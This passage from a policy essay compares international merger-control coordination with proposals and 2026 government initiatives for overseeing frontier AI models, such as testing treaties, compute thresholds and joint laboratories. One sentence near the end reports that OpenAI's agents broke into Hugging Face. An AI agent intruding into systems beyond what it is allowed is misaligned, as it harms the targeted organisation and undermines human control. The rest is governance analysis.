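The committee also foresaw legal problems. An American agency may have no power to demand a sale of assets that is needed only to protect German customers. An authority that waits for the coordinator may miss its own deadline, after which the companies can merge. The committee suggested that the United States and the EU go first, because they had the most experience working together. It also considered a coordinator that would weigh a merger's benefits and harms across the whole world, but called this "a distant vision". One obstacle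 was a 1963 Supreme Court ruling that appears to prevent American courts from accepting harm in one market in return for benefits in another.

### A lead authority whose decision binds

Budzinski prefers a binding version. An international panel of competition authorities would appoint one of them to lead each case that more than a set number of countries, perhaps three or five, would otherwise review. The panel would choose the authority that best met four criteria:

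- The companies make a large share of their sales on its territory.
- It enforces a working competition law that does not discriminate against foreigners.
- It has enough staff and expertise for the case.
- It has shown that it will protect customers in other countries as well as its own.

The lead authority would apply its own law but count the effects on customers everywhere. Officials from the other affected countries would join its team, supply local evidence and argue for their concerns. Those countries' authorities would then have to accept its decision. The panel would hear complaints that a lead authority had neglected foreign customers and could refuse to appoint that authority again, but it would not decide any mergers.

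Companies would face a single review, and authorities could not issue incompatible decisions. Countries would also keep their different laws. Budzinski considers this an advantage over a single world law because authorities can learn from one another's methods.

The main objection is that the lead authority might favour its own country. Suppose a merger would save companies in the lead country $60 million a year, but cost customers there $20 million and customers abroad $90 million. The lead country would gain $40 million even though all the countries together would lose $50 million. Budzinski thinks that such cases are rare and that lobbying by domestic companies is a more likely source of bias. An authority that gave in to lobbying would risk losing future appointments.

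That penalty works only if another authority can take over. Budzinski acknowledges that a few large authorities, or even just the American and EU ones, might end up leading every case. The panel could hardly exclude the United States if that left only the EU. Smaller countries might also stop accepting decisions they had no real influence over.

A lead authority could miss local effects too. García Pabón and Hogg report the criticism that countries might rely on the leader to save money and give too little attention to their own markets. For example, Chile saw no problem with Walmart's attempt to buy Cornershop, but Mexico saw a serious one. If Chile had led the case, its officials would have had to understand Mexican online shopping well enough to object to a deal that raised no concerns in their own market.

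### A competition agency for the world

The most ambitious proposal was a single agency to review cross-border mergers, usually as part of the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to García Pabón and Hogg, supporters chose the WTO because it already settled disputes between states, followed a principle of non-discrimination, and had a way to arrange payments between countries. If a merger would benefit one country by $90 million and cost another $30 million, the first could compensate the second and both would be better off. Supporters also thought national reviews might miss the most important effects of a merger in a worldwide market.

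Critics considered the idea politically implausible outside the EU. They also argued that experience with trade policy did not prepare the WTO to regulate companies. The WTO's history supports the first criticism. Its members began studying competition rules in 1997 but dropped the subject from trade negotiations in 2004. They had been discussing general principles and cooperation, which would have taken much less power from governments than an agency that could prohibit mergers.

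### Why the proposals stalled

García Pabón and Hogg find that these proposals have made no progress since 2014 and that few ambitious new ones have appeared. Budzinski doubted in 2014 that governments had the political will for them, but returned to the subject in a 2018 journal article, *Lead Jurisdiction Concepts*.

Governments built a looser system instead. Officials joined the International Competition Network, countries signed more than 200 cooperation agreements on competition, and the OECD updated its recommendation. Digital communication also made it easier for case teams to talk. García Pabón and Hogg think these changes reduced interest in global reform without completely solving the problems that had prompted it. Governments got compatible decisions in most cases without giving up any power.

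Australia and New Zealand appoint senior commissioners from each other's authorities to work on cases that affect both countries. Southeast Asian authorities discussed a portal for sharing merger information in 2023, but had announced nothing more about it by late 2024.

As Hartley argues, the voluntary system still lets the strictest authority determine the worldwide outcome. It also depends on goodwill. Global Legal Post's *Editors’ Introduction* (2026) to a guide on merger control argues that the old conventions about "lead" regulators and comity no longer apply in the same way. It connects this change with geopolitical turbulence, which would also make a binding system harder to negotiate.

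### The European exception

The EU has the kind of single merger review that the rest of the world could not agree on. The legal commentary *Illumina/Grail* explains that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over large mergers. For example, it reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. It leaves the case to a national authority if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

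Once the Commission has a case, the member states cannot review it under their own competition laws. They can still intervene to protect certain other interests, such as public security. The American system is less centralised, because the states can bring their own cases.

The arrangement works because the member states share laws, courts and political institutions as well as a merger authority. EU law takes precedence over national law, so a German minister cannot use a German statute to overturn the Commission's decision. Companies and governments can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whose judgments they must obey. Each member state nominates one of the commissioners who vote on the most important decisions. National competition authorities advise on difficult cases but have no veto.

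Even with these institutions in place, the member states took until 1989 to adopt a merger regulation and create the single review. The Commission had proposed a regulation in 1973, and the treaty that founded the common market dated from 1957.

The system has also survived serious disagreement. When the Commission prohibited the merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2019, the French and German governments suggested that ministers should be able to override it in some cases. The EU did not adopt the suggestion, and the prohibition stood. Britain left the system as part of leaving the EU, and the CMA then blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision, rejecting terms that the Commission accepted. Under the single review, one decision would normally have covered Britain and the EU.

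Other regions have struggled to copy the EU's competition regime, which Budzinski considered the only effective supranational one in 2014. The Andean Community in South America and a West African economic union also had competition agencies, but these were rather inactive.

Similarly, the EU's AI Act gives the Commission, rather than 27 national authorities, exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore deals with one EU regulator for these rules, but the Commission cannot make decisions for Britain or the United States.

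### Proposals for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to centralise decisions about frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and proposes a conditional safety treaty of its own.

| Proposal | What would the international arrangement decide? | Who would have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Whether a country's regulation of AI meets international standards | Certified countries, which would restrict trade in AI products with the others |
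| Conditional safety treaty | Whether a model poses an unacceptable risk | Member countries, which would have to make developers pause |
| Joint laboratory | How to build the most powerful models safely | Member countries, whose companies could not build such models themselves |

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in 2023, under which a new International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify countries instead of individual models. Budzinski's panel would similarly supervise competition authorities without deciding their cases. The trade restrictions in Trager's proposal are meant to encourage countries to join. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement.

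The restrictions would put strong pressure on a country that wanted to sell AI to members, but only if the leading AI countries belonged. If the United States stayed out, members would have to restrict their own companies' access to the best American models. They might well decide that this hurt them more than it hurt the United States.

Under the conditional treaty, countries would set a threshold for the computing power used in training. AI institutes would test every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Governments could look for secret training by tracking chip sales, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centres. An international body might carry out the inspections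 to reduce suspicion between states.

Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership necessary, but their provisions do not specify what happens if the American institute finds a model acceptable and the Chinese one does not. Letting any institute order a pause would give the strictest one a veto, as the strictest authority has in merger control, but reserving that power for the developer's home institute would give other countries little protection.

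The institutes would also have to make a judgement that their tests cannot yet fully support. Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

Researchers also disagree on the threshold. The international proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The lowest would cover a great many ordinary models, while the highest equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

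Joint laboratories would centralise AI development as well as review. One proposal reserves all models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an international laboratory and bans everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Companies would have to give up work they have been doing for years. The equivalent in merger control would be an international agency that ran the companies as well as reviewing their deals.

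Appointing a lead authority for each model would be less drastic, but Budzinski's criteria suggest that governments would struggle to choose one. The institute in the developer's country is the obvious candidate, because Scholefield and colleagues expect that other institutes may not get the access they need for the most sensitive tests. But Budzinski wanted to choose leaders by where the customers were, partly because an authority has a reason to favour producers in its own country. For most Western frontier models, the home institute would be CAISI, which has few staff and little independence from the White House. Britain's institute has more resources but lacks legal powers, while the Commission's powers don't entitle it to decide for countries outside the EU.

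### What governments proposed in 2026

Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China led the initiative, and the founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. A Chinese state news report, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes general aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to test a model or delay its release.

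Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, and the Finnish president's office published it. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text creates no obligations and does not specify the thresholds. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or Britain.

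The next day President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The American companies were more open to the idea, and on 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre wants every country to immediately license AI systems and exclude companies that break basic safety rules. This would not require an international body, but a small country that excluded a large developer might lose more than the developer did.

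In November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Canadian prime minister's office published. They committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks, built on existing arrangements such as the international network of AI institutes. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. Every government except France had already signed the September call.

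The Paris declaration leaves oversight with national authorities, so it is closer to the International Competition Network than to a lead authority. A standard format would still help examiners compare results without first working out how each test had been run. However, merger cooperation grew around the United States and the EU, the two authorities whose decisions mattered most to large companies, and neither the American government nor the European Commission was an original signatory of the declaration.

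### Should a voluntary network come first?

Merger control offers an argument for starting with voluntary cooperation among AI examiners and adding binding powers later:

1. Examiners can begin cooperating immediately if they keep their own powers.
2. Working together makes their methods more alike and builds trust.
3. A body with binding powers needs this common ground, because governments will not obey decisions that they consider arbitrary.
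4. Countries can afford to wait while the common ground develops.

The growth of the competition network supports the first premise. So does the network of AI institutes, which ran joint tests within months of its launch. But members that keep their own powers can also stop cooperating. In September, for example, Britain lost access to American models.

Fairly good evidence supports the second premise. Budzinski credits the competition network with considerably reducing differences in practice, and most authorities have moved towards similar legal tests. Other influences, such as shared training in economics, may explain part of the change. The AI institutes have at least learned which differences in method affect their results, and they need to know this before they can agree on a standard.

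The EU's history fits the third premise, since its members shared a body of law and a court for decades before they agreed on a single merger review. This history does not prove that every binding body needs that much time to form. A new authority can also create common ground by deciding cases, as the Commission did once it started reviewing mergers. But it needs some initial test to apply, and governments have not agreed on one for AI models.

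The fourth premise is much weaker for AI than for mergers. The OECD adopted its first recommendation on cooperation in 1967, and the competition network began 34 years later. During that time, a bad decision might stop a useful merger or raise prices in one industry. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a hundredfold increase in two years if the trend continues. Examiners could spend years agreeing on how to test one generation of models while developers released several more. If one of those models helped somebody make a biological weapon, or if a developer published its weights, a later agreement could not undo the damage.

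This is a good reason not to copy the timetable of merger cooperation, but urgency does not produce an agreed test or make a reluctant government sign. Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may support strong measures only after seeing concrete harm, so they want countries to require reports of AI incidents now. The events of 2026 partly support that expectation. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaders of 20 countries issued a call for stronger control that mentioned such incidents, but the American president still rejected international governance.

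Governments could shorten the process by making a few narrow commitments binding while the network works on the rest. For example, they could agree that if two institutes independently found that a model gave reliable help with making a biological weapon, every member would bar its developers from publishing the weights for 90 days. They would only have to agree on one dangerous result instead of a general standard of acceptable risk, and no country would need to accept a foreign authority's decision about ordinary releases. The rule would do little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But it would commit them to much less than a treaty covering every powerful model.
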